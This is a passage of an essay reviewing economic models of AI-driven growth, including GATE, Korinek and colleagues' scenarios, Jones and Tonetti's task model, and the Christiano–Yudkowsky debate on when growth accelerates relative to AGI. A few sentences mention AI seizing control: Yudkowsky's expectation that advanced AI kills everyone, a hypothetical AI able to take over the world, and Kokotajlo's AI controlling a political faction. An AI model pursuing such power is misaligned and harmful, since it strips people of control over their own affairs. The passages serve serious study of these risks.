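Potlogea and Ho report growth by the share of tasks automated, not by years before AGI. With the standard settings, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

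These shares cover all economically useful tasks, including physical ones. Korinek and colleagues classify 62 percent of US workers as cognitive, so if AI automates cognitive work before physical work, AGI arrives when AI can do very roughly 60 percent of GATE's tasks. Growth then passes 20 percent about halfway to AGI, when AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent at about the same time as AGI arrives. Converting this into years requires a separate estimate of how fast AI progresses. If AI took two years to go from 30 to 60 percent of tasks, growth would pass 20 percent about two years before AGI.

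GATE's high growth depends on rapid automation. The standard settings imply an elasticity of about 0.6. At that value, the ceiling calculation suggests that making 30 percent of labour tasks free would multiply output by about 1.4 if displaced workers stayed idle, or 1.7 if they all moved to other tasks. For growth to rise from 3 to 20 percent, that gain would have to come within roughly two to four years, unless investment in other equipment supplied part of the growth.

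Because the results looked too high, the team added three optional frictions:

- **Research spillovers.** When a developer makes a discovery, other firms and customers receive much of the benefit. Developers therefore invest less in research than would be best for society.
- **Investor uncertainty.** Investors do not know how far automation can go. In the test, they see a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can automate everything, so they invest more cautiously.
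- **Workers who cannot switch.** People whose tasks AI takes over do not move to the remaining tasks, so the bottlenecks stay as tight as before.

With all three frictions, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about two thirds of the way to AGI by the same rough conversion. The fastest-growing East Asian economies reached similar rates in the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30 percent, but only around the point where AI can do all tasks, including physical ones. If the threshold for acceleration is 30 percent, acceleration would therefore come after AGI.

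### Testing GATE against the present

The dates GATE produces are its least believable results. Its standard run projects world growth of 23 percent in 2027, more than seven times the recent rate. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible" and use the model for general lessons rather than forecasts of particular years.

In the same run, the world invests 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest announced, has commitments of 500 billion dollars. The planner invests so much because the world pays workers about 50 trillion dollars a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce much of that value. Reaching full automation even slightly sooner is therefore worth an enormous sum.

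Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than in their model. Adding research spillovers hardly changes the model's investment figure for 2025. Adding investor uncertainty as well lowers it from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, which is still around 16 trillion dollars. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may be underestimating AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

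The excess investment casts doubt on the growth rates as well as the dates. With less money for chips and research, AI would take over fewer tasks each year, so growth would be lower at every share of tasks automated. The 20 percent growth at 30 percent automation, and even the 12 percent growth with frictions, are therefore better read as results for a world that invests far more than ours does.

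In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell points out that for world output to rise by that much, even miners who dig ore by hand and low-paid cleaners would have to become far more productive on average, or other sectors would have to grow even faster to compensate. Fradkin doubts that housing construction and clinical trials could speed up so soon.

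Benzell and Fradkin's main technical objection is to how GATE links computing power to automation. GATE uses an S-shaped curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and they see little evidence for that shape. They are equally unconvinced by its starting point, which treats 10 percent of tasks as already automated. Since the curve determines how many tasks AI takes over each year, a different shape could produce a much slower rise in growth.

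They also object to using one elasticity for every pair of tasks, which implies that trimming hedges substitutes for driving a bus as easily as for any other task. Automating a task may also add very little to output. For example, software now writes the transcripts of their podcast, but without it they would probably not publish transcripts, so the software has not freed anyone to do other work.

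Golub is more favourable and recommends publication, but he too doubts that the relationship between people and AI will stay fixed. Early AI might do routine work and make experienced staff more productive, then later AI might supervise or replace them. New tasks may also appear, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. If people keep finding such work, full automation comes later and bottlenecks last longer.

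Potlogea and Ho acknowledge criticisms of GATE from both sides. Some critics say it neglects robots, market power and the slow spread of technology. Others consider it too conservative because it leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI and does not allow software to improve explosively while the economy grows at an ordinary pace. Potlogea and Ho conclude that near-certainty in either direction is unjustified.

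They also warn that a modeller who keeps adding obstacles until growth looks normal has assumed the result. This is a fair reply to critics who object only to the size of the growth rates, but it does not answer the objection to the automation curve, because the three frictions leave the curve's shape unchanged. Stricter bottlenecks are a better test, and Potlogea and Ho report that large accelerations usually still occur under them.

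### Half of cognitive work by 2030

In scenarios published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues avoid the disputed link between computing power and automation by choosing a path for AI directly and calculating its effect on the US economy. They therefore estimate how fast the economy would grow if AI spread at a given pace, but not whether AI will spread at that pace.

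| Scenario | Share of cognitive work AI does at the start of 2030 | GDP growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 6 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Substantial | 19 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Extreme | 48 percent | 15.4 percent |

Without AI, growth would be 2 percent, so the modest scenario is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities, use and effects, and ran the model on their answers. The median result was 5.3 percent growth, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 10 percent.

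The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent mainly because AI spreads so quickly near the end. The range of tasks within AI's reach and its use on those tasks both follow S-shaped curves, and the amount of work AI does is the product of the two. The formulas in the paper give the following path:

| Start of year | Cognitive work within AI's reach | Cognitive work AI actually does |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 percent | 4 percent |
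| 2028 | 47 percent | 12 percent |
| 2029 | 66 percent | 27 percent |
| 2030 | 80 percent | 48 percent |

AI takes over about 25 percent of cognitive work between mid-2026 and the end of 2028, and another 21 percent in the final year, 2029. AI also becomes cheaper to use for the work it already does.

Much of the resulting growth comes from the extra machines, including chips, that firms buy to do work people used to do. In the final year, productivity growth accounts for about 7 of the 15 percentage points of growth. The rest must come from additional capital, since employment is falling.

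This result depends on how readily investors provide the capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because investors around the world finance computing equipment and builders can install it in a year or two.

The model probably overstates growth by leaving out some effects, such as any fall in spending caused by unemployment, which reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario. But the scenarios also exclude rapid progress in robotics and feedback from new ideas to further automation, both of which would raise growth. The figures are for the United States. World growth would probably rise less at first if AI could take over fewer tasks in poorer countries, where more people do physical work.

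Growth passes lower thresholds earlier. GDP at the start of 2030 is 40 percent higher than in mid-2026, and less than half of that rise comes in the final year. Growth must have averaged about 7 percent over the preceding two and a half years, so it passes 5 percent before 2029.

Korinek and colleagues' projections stop at 2030 and give no date for AGI, but extending their curves gives a rough estimate of the gap. In the extreme scenario, AI becomes able to do 95 percent of cognitive work at the start of 2032 and 99 percent in 2034, so growth would pass 15 percent two to four years before AGI. In the substantial scenario, AI reaches 95 percent only in 2039, about nine years after growth passes 5 percent. These are conversion gaps of −2 to −4 years and about −9 years, not leads, because the scenarios already allow for incomplete use of AI.

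## Models in which bottlenecks hold growth down

Growth accelerates early in the models above largely because AI takes over work within a few years. Other economists divide production into tasks in the same way but expect much slower growth, because in their models people keep some essential work for decades.

Robin Hanson published an early version in 2001. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds intelligent machines to a simple growth model with cautious inputs. Output grows by 4.3 percent a year until the machines are widely used, then by about 40 percent a year, roughly the rate at which computing improves.

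The jump happens because the number of workers stops limiting production. At first computers are expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage over people. They make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise, but each extra computer helps less because the number of people working alongside it hardly grows. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, a firm that is short of workers can buy computers instead. Suppose a firm's annual budget buys 100 machine clerks, which wear out within the year. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year, the same budget buys 140 clerks the next year and 196 the year after. If machines do nearly all the work, output can grow almost as fast as their number.

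Computing has improved at about this rate. The hundred-million-fold rise in transistors since the early 1970s that Jones describes equals roughly 40 percent growth a year. US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year, which fits Hanson's account of the period when people still do most jobs.

### How growth can stay steady during automation

Automation has continued for more than a century without a jump like Hanson's. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) explains how this can happen. When machines take over a task, more of the economy's income goes to the owners of machines. But as machines multiply, their output becomes cheap, and if the elasticity of substitution is below one, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. The two effects can cancel out, so that machines do more of the work every year while growth and the division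 of income hardly change. An earlier version of the paper suggests that growth may depend less on what an economy is good at than on what is essential and hard to improve.

A short calculation gives the resulting growth rate. Suppose machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The people who did those tasks move to the others, so each remaining task gets about 2 percent more labour. The economy also has slightly fewer bottleneck tasks, which adds a little more. With σ for the elasticity of substitution, the two effects together give

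**growth in output per worker ≈ automation rate ÷ (1 − σ),**

provided that labour's share of income stays constant and nothing else changes productivity. At σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 2 percent gives growth of 2.9 percent. The rate applies to the tasks people still do, so growth stays steady even though machines take over fewer tasks each year: two when people do 100 tasks, but only one when they do 50.

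A century of automation may therefore produce only ordinary growth. AI would raise growth only if it sped up automation or completed it.

### Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to US data in *Past Automation and Future AI*. They released it as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November 2026, after several drafts with different numbers. The March 2026 draft contains both the historical estimates and the simulations.

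In this model, the economy has a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential, and new technology provides new ways of doing them. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. A firm switches a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes in later years, because productivity at that task now grows as fast as machines improve.

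Jones and Tonetti write the growth of total factor productivity as

**productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).**

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with every source of growth unrelated to automation. The estimates for US private business from 1950 to 2023 are a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year, a capital share of 35 percent, and a rate of machine improvement 3.6 percentage points a year higher than people's. Together they imply growth of −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the official figure. Nearly all growth therefore comes from machines improving at the tasks they have taken over.

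These estimates depend on how quickly machines took over tasks, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. People's share fell from 67 to 19 percent, an average decline of 1.7 percent a year.

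They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do easily what people find hard, such as solving complex equations, but struggle with walking or handling objects.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth after 1950 would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no further tasks. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little, because the tasks people still do limit output.

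The result is sensitive to ChatGPT's judgements. If the true automation rate was half as high as measured, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The January draft called this measurement the key "weak link" in the results.

Historical data alone are also not enough to determine the elasticity of substitution, because strong bottlenecks with fast automation fit past growth about as well as weaker bottlenecks with slower automation. An automation rate of 1.7 percent and an elasticity of 0.3 imply that output per worker grows 2.4 percent a year, while a rate of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.6 imply 2.5 percent. If the automation rate is 1.7 percent, though, a high elasticity looks doubtful. An elasticity of 0.5 would require a baseline of −0.9 percent a year, meaning that everything apart from automation had made the economy less productive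 for seven decades.

### The two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines become cheaper than people for more tasks. Output rises, and research spending rises with it. Automation also makes research cheaper.

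Two features slow this loop. New ideas become harder to find, so in the long run the stock of ideas grows only a third as fast as research effort. The tasks that humans still do also limit how much the better machines can add to output.

Whether the loop eventually runs away depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It measures how strongly growth in output feeds back through research and automation into further growth. Above 1, each round is stronger than the last and growth explodes. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. From the historical figures they estimate

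**Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth of total output.**

In the simulation where AI continues past patterns, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, or roughly 1; the paper's exact value is 0.95. In the other simulation, the automation rate starts at 4 percent, and machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Φ is then about 2.

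If past patterns continue, annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be under steady growth. In the version where the tasks left to humans fall towards zero but never reach it, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

In the computer-sector simulation, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That couldn't happen in a real economy. It happens in the model because no limit on land, energy or materials stops the feedback loop once human work no longer limits it.

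The intervals in this simulation are more useful than its dates, because it begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent per person, a rate the actual US economy did not sustain. Once computer-style automation starts, growth takes about ten years to reach 6 percent, twenty to reach almost 10 percent, and nearly forty to explode. If this automation began in 2027, growth would pass 6 percent around 2037.

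Revised simulations that Jones showed in May 2026 have somewhat faster growth, reaching 13 percent in the computer-style case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of the work, gives 2040 as the year growth reaches that rate. Results for the case that continues past patterns barely changed.

Even in these models, growth accelerates modestly before full automation. In the computer-style case, growth passes 5 percent about three decades before machines can do everything. The gap between this acceleration and AGI would be shorter, because full automation here includes physical work. Growth becomes very high only when the last human tasks are disappearing. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to about the rate at which people improve at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year.

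Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his journal essay, cautiously suggests that growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Jones finished the essay before Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has been an employee there, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026.

These growth paths do not automatically apply if AGI arrives in 2030. In the model, firms use machines as soon as they are cheaper than workers, so slow growth goes together with slow progress in what machines can do cheaply. Early AGI is consistent with four decades of gradual acceleration only if AI stays expensive or firms leave capable AI unused for a long time.

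### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas doubt that growth will pass 10 percent soon, but they agree that standard theory allows it. They derive explosive growth themselves by slightly extending a textbook growth model so that machines replace labour, which removes the limit that a scarce workforce places on investment. They object that this result requires five conditions to hold together.

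**Automation must be fast and cover the whole economy.** Under the formula for growth in output per worker, growth of 10 percent a year requires machines to take over 6.7 percent of remaining human work each year if the elasticity is 0.3, or 3.8 percent if it is 0.6. Jones and Tonetti measure rates of 1.7 percent for US private business and 4.2 percent for the computer industry. The whole economy would have to automate about 60 percent faster than its fastest-changing industry at the lower elasticity, or nearly as fast at the higher one. This is the strongest of the five objections, but it relies on past rates of automation, and Moll and Imas themselves expect AI's abilities to break with the past.

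**Fast growth requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** Growth statistics weight each product by its share of spending. If AI services make up 10 percent of spending and their output rises by 50 percent in a year, they add 5 percentage points to growth. If their share has fallen to 2 percent, the same rise adds 1 point. Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards messy jobs that machines cannot fully take over, services in which the customer wants a person, and goods that need scarce physical inputs. The falling share of US income that goes to computers supports this expectation. But AI's share of spending shrinks as its prices fall, so a sudden expansion can add a lot to growth before the shift is complete. The argument is therefore stronger against a long boom than against a single very fast year.

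**Someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it.** Workers who lose their jobs may spend less, and firms that expect weak sales may not build. A government could replace lost spending with transfers, so weak demand need not last, but it could easily delay growth by some years. The investment requirement is harder to avoid. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Keeping that ratio constant takes investment of 2.5 × (growth + 5 percent) of output:

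| Annual growth of output | Investment needed, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 20 percent |
| 5 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 37.5 percent |
| 15 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 percent | 87.5 percent |

An economy cannot invest 87.5 percent of its output for long, so sustained growth of 30 percent needs capital that produces far more per dollar than today's. Cheaper chips and robots could provide it. If a machine that can do a worker's job falls to a tenth of today's price, buying it takes a tenth of the investment. A one-year jump in growth is easier, because AI can help firms get more out of equipment they already have.

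**AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.** Jones notes that when every link in a chain is essential, an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. But the losses would have to be very large to change the outcome. To bring growth down from 15 to 10 percent, attacks would have to destroy more than 4 percent of output in that year, and a further 4 percent in each following year to keep it there. Attacks could also slow growth indirectly by making firms reluctant to hand work to AI, which would make the first condition less likely to hold.

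**For growth to stay high for decades, AI must speed up technology by automating research.** The gains from automating any fixed set of tasks run out. But a brief period of double-digit growth is possible without automated research. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, automation of existing work and a surge of investment lift US growth past 15 percent, and new ideas contribute almost nothing.

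Moll and Imas say that all five conditions must hold, but the first year of growth above 10 percent would not require all of them. The conditions are also not independent. AI that can do most office work cheaply would probably also help with research and attract investment, so multiplying five separate probabilities would understate the chance of fast growth.

Their advice to think about income levels has a similar limit. Growth of 16.6 percent a year makes an economy ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30, which is hard to believe. But one year at that rate makes it only a sixth richer, and the date when growth first reaches a threshold depends on a single year's growth. Their doubts are most persuasive for thresholds of 15 or 30 percent. They give little reason to doubt growth of 5 percent, since their own baseline is 4 to 5 percent.

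### Why these models disagree with GATE

In both GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends on essential tasks that machines gradually take over. In GATE, growth is above 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's computer-style simulation, people start with about a fifth of all tasks, and machines take over at least 4 percent of the tasks people still do each year. After ten years, machines have taken over about a third of the tasks people started with, but growth is only 6 percent.

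One difference is the elasticity of substitution. GATE's substitution parameter is −0.65, which gives an elasticity of 1 ÷ 1.65, or about 0.6, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. A second difference is how quickly machines take over work. The formula for output per worker separates the two. The table shows annual growth while machines take over 30 percent of human work, if firms build enough equipment to keep labour's share of income constant:

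| Years to take over 30 percent of human work | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 10 | 5.2 percent | 9.3 percent |
| 3 | 18.5 percent | 35 percent |

Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.6 nearly doubles growth, while cutting the time automation takes from 20 years to 3 multiplies it by about seven. At either elasticity, growth exceeds 15 percent if automation takes 3 years and stays below 5 percent if it takes 20. The pace of automation therefore matters more than the elasticity, unless the elasticity is close to one, in which case even modest automation produces enormous gains. The higher growth figures are probably too high, because labour's share would fall during such rapid automation and output would then grow more slowly than the formula implies.

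Bayesian Investor reports that Jones and Tonetti's newer draft lowers the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.2, which should tighten the bottlenecks. Projected growth by 2040 nevertheless rose from almost 10 percent to 13 percent, so other changes to the model must have outweighed the lower elasticity.

The models also differ in how fast AI labour can grow. Jones and Tonetti's economy invests a fixed 20 percent of output in equipment of every kind. GATE's planner can invest far more in AI, and better software gets more out of existing chips. The extra investment and better software make AI cheap enough to take over new tasks sooner, so they affect growth mainly by speeding up automation.

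Evidence about that pace is mixed. Jones and Tonetti rely on seven decades of data, but their series end between 2017 and 2023, before firms used much of today's AI. Bayesian Investor argues that AI which learns across many kinds of task breaks the old pattern, in which engineers built a separate machine for each job. The post predicts robots that can do general human labour around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to robots. Its main evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks in tests by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. Those tests mostly involve computer work, so they are much better evidence for fast cognitive automation than for fast progress in robotics.

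Actual use of AI will be a better guide than either trend. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI's share of cognitive work rises from 4 to 12 percent during 2027. If cognitive work is 62 percent of all work, AI would take over about 5 percent of human work that year, three times the historical rate of automation. An increase of that size would support the models in which growth accelerates early, while an increase of 1 or 2 percent would be close to the historical rate.

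### Fast growth with permanent bottlenecks

Permanent bottlenecks limit how much output can rise, but a large rise can still come quickly. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of all work, and people must always do the remaining 5 percent. Even at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output rises to 3.6 times its old level. The gain adds 3.3 percent a year if it is spread over 40 years, 14 percent over ten years, and 29 percent over five. With ordinary growth added, the five-year case passes the 30 percent threshold.

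This reply depends on machines taking over physical work as well. At the same elasticity, AI that takes over only cognitive work could produce a year of 30 percent growth, but only if the whole change happened within about a year and some displaced workers moved into physical work immediately. With bottlenecks this strong, growth probably won't reach 30 percent until robots can do physical work.

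## Whether AGI could arrive before earlier AI is widely used

Davidson's model and GATE base the timing of the acceleration on what AI can do, but growth speeds up only once people use AI. If adoption takes longer than the advance from partly to fully capable AI, AGI arrives before growth accelerates, even when much weaker AI could have pushed growth past the threshold.

### Christiano's argument that growth comes first

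The best-known argument that growth will accelerate before AGI arrives comes from a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, which revisited some of Robin Hanson's older ideas, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate that followed. Christiano expects a slow transition, which he defines as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He reasons that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is only very powerful. This weaker AI might raise growth to 50 percent a year instead of 100 percent, and it would probably arrive years earlier.

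The argument has four premises:

1. A weaker version of AGI is easier to build, so it comes first by a useful margin.
2. The weaker version has almost as large an effect on output.
3. Developers build it as soon as it would pay.
4. Firms put it to work before something much better replaces it.

To defend the third premise, Christiano gives the example of a developer who can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another developer could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. On the fourth premise, he accepts that firms are slow to adopt today's AI but expects them to adopt very powerful AI quickly, so adopting AI of intermediate power should take an intermediate amount of time.

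His prediction is hard to reconcile with early AGI. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and output first doubles within a single year in 2031. The prediction requires a four-year doubling to finish before 2031 starts, so that doubling must begin by the start of 2027, and growth must average 19 percent a year over those four years. World growth was still far below that in late 2026. Anyone who expects AGI in 2030 must therefore expect growth to jump almost immediately, expect the first one-year doubling to come several years after AGI, or reject the prediction.

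### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied in 2021 that growth would most likely stay around 5 percent a year until advanced AI kills everyone, which he expects to happen unless people first learn to control it.

He mainly disputes the second premise, arguing that an AI with 95 percent of the necessary technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of its ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing at 1.001. If AI's ability to improve itself has a similar threshold, an AI just below it could be far less useful than one just above.

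Christiano answers that AI developers select for usefulness, which evolution did not, so usefulness should rise more smoothly in AI than it did between chimpanzees and humans. He accepts that nuclear weapons are an exception to the usual pattern of gradual technological progress.

Commercial AI has so far supported Christiano's first and third premises. Developers have sold a long series of partly capable systems, each better than the last. The Bitcoin example is also weaker than it looks, because GDP depends on the sales of a whole industry, and Yudkowsky accepts that industries sometimes earn money before they develop their most important product. But even a very profitable industry can be too small to affect world growth much. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, and AI revenue alone does not show that he is wrong.

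If Yudkowsky is right about extinction, the conversion gap has no value at high thresholds, because growth never reaches them.

### Kokotajlo's argument that GDP moves late

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the most important events may happen before economic output changes much. He is mainly concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The AI abilities that would bring this about may differ from those that would speed up the economy, and the two effects may take different amounts of time. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction, but speeding up the world economy takes AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, along with new products and factories.

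He cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. This shows that power can shift long before output does, but it is weak evidence about AGI, which is neither a conquest nor a point of no return.

In one of his scenarios, the first human-level AGI costs 10,000 dollars for each hour of thought, 200 times as much as a worker who costs 50 dollars an hour. The AI would match the worker's cost in 2.3 years if its price fell tenfold each year, or in 7.6 years if its price only halved each year. AGI would come before the acceleration in growth by roughly that long, unless cheaper and less capable AI had already raised growth.

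### How steady AI progress can produce a sudden jump in growth

Economic growth can also jump without any sudden advance in AI. While AI is a small part of the economy, even very fast growth in its output hardly changes total output.

Suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, while AI produces 0.1. Total output is the sum of the two. The table compares two cases, one where AI output triples each year and one where it grows tenfold each year.

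| Year | AI output if it triples | Growth of total output | AI output if it grows tenfold | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | | 0.1 | |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.2 percent | 1 | 3.9 percent |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.6 percent | 10 | 12 percent |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.7 percent | 100 | 80 percent |
| 4 | 8.1 | 7.8 percent | 1,000 | 432 percent |
| 5 | 24 | 16 percent | | |
| 6 | 73 | 37 percent | | |
| 7 | 219 | 78 percent | | |
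| 8 | 656 | 129 percent | | |

Christiano predicts that total output will double over four years before it starts to double within one. This only just happens if AI output triples each year. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the prediction clearly fails, because growth in total output rises from 4 to 80 percent in two years. The threshold is a growth factor of about 3.2 a year for AI output.

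Recent revenue has grown at least that fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. If AI output kept growing eightfold a year, it would go from a thousandth of world output to all of it in a little over three years, so shortages of chips, power or customers must slow it at some point. Revenue is also only a rough guide to output, since Todd expects competition to hold prices below the value customers receive, and some spending on AI replaces other purchases.

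Christiano accepts much of this arithmetic. He first put the chance that his prediction would fail at 30 percent and later raised it to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly because of cases close to the dividing line. But he thinks that simply adding AI's output to people's makes the jump look more sudden than it would be. People and AI can produce more together than they would separately, so AI should raise total output while its own share is still small. In the task-based models, weaker AI also has this early value, although bottlenecks limit it.

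The example also doesn't determine when AGI arrives, because AI output depends on both the number of copies and their ability. If AGI arrives in year 2 of the tripling case, when AI makes up less than 1 percent of output, growth passes 5 percent two years later and 30 percent four years later.

### What past doublings show

Applied to history, Christiano's prediction implies that whenever world output doubled in some number of years, it should already have doubled within a period at most four times as long. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), with Kokotajlo as corresponding author, tested this on estimates of output going back to prehistory and found one clear exception and one probable one.

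The clear exception is the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, which took 1,000 years, although output had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of farming, is probably another. It took 6,000 years, and AI Impacts found no earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The evidence for this second exception is thin, because the study ruled out an earlier doubling by extending the growth rate of the preceding 15,000 years. It estimated that output would have taken about 45,000 years to double at that rate.

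Growth also accelerated in stages during and after the industrial revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by 0.3 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.9 percent from 1820 to 1870, 2.1 percent from 1870 to 1913, and 4.9 percent from 1950 to 1973. At those rates, output doubles in about 217, 75, 33 and 14 years. The largest change, between the first two periods, cut the doubling time to about a third of its earlier length.

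If AI cut the doubling time of output by two thirds at each step, it would fall from today's 23 years to 7.7 years, then 2.6, then 0.9. Annual growth would be about 9 percent for nearly eight years, then about 30 percent for two and a half years, before output began doubling in under a year. To reach that pace before AGI arrives, growth would have to start accelerating about a decade earlier.

History therefore offers some evidence that growth will accelerate gradually, but not that the acceleration will start before AGI. Christiano's prediction would still hold if growth began its gradual rise the year after AGI arrives. The exceptions are also few but important, because one of them, farming, changed how people produce things more deeply than any earlier technology, and AI might do the same.

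### How long firms take to reorganise

Firms rarely get much from a new technology by adding it to their old routines. They have to redesign jobs, train staff and rewrite procedures, and they usually record this work as a cost instead of an investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises.

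A firm with 100 workers might move five of them to redesigning its customer service around AI. Its measured output falls by about 5 percent, even though the five are building something valuable. Two years later the new system lets the firm produce 15 percent more, and the statistics include that increase but never counted the investment behind it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this idea to computer hardware and software, and estimate that by the end of 2017, US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed.

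The dip can delay a modest acceleration in measured growth, but it can't hide a very large one. If the staff time that firms spend on redesign rises by 1 percent of GDP in a year, measured growth that year is about one percentage point lower. That could reduce measured growth from 5.5 percent to 4.5 percent, below a 5 percent threshold, but it would make little difference if growth were 30 percent.

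Electricity took about four decades to raise factory productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and many just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and engineers could lay out the floor to suit the work. Motors supplied about half of factory power by 1919, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. Computers took about 25 years to raise US productivity growth, from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 to the mid-1990s.

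These figures overstate the lag because they include time spent waiting for better and cheaper equipment, as well as time spent reorganising work. The motors of 1882 and the microprocessors of 1971 were not yet good or cheap enough to raise growth much, even if people used them eagerly. AI also reaches firms through computers and networks they already own. A lag of 25 or 40 years is therefore a poor guess for AI, but the history makes a lag of only a few months doubtful for any AI that needs new workflows.

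*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of automated work that helps explain why the redesign matters so much. It treats production as a sequence of steps. Firms decide how to group these steps into jobs, and they can hand a run of neighbouring steps to AI as one automated "chain".

An insurance claim might have five steps that each take a person 10 minutes: reading the claim, checking the policy, phoning the customer, calculating the payment and writing the letter. If AI can do everything except the phone call, a worker makes the call and might spend five minutes checking the AI's work before it and another five checking the work after it. The claim then takes 20 minutes of human time instead of 50. Once AI can also make the call, the worker needs only one five-minute check. Automating the other four steps makes the worker two and a half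 times as productive, and automating the call adds another factor of four. A firm might therefore reasonably delay its redesign until AI can do the whole job.

### Competence and coordination

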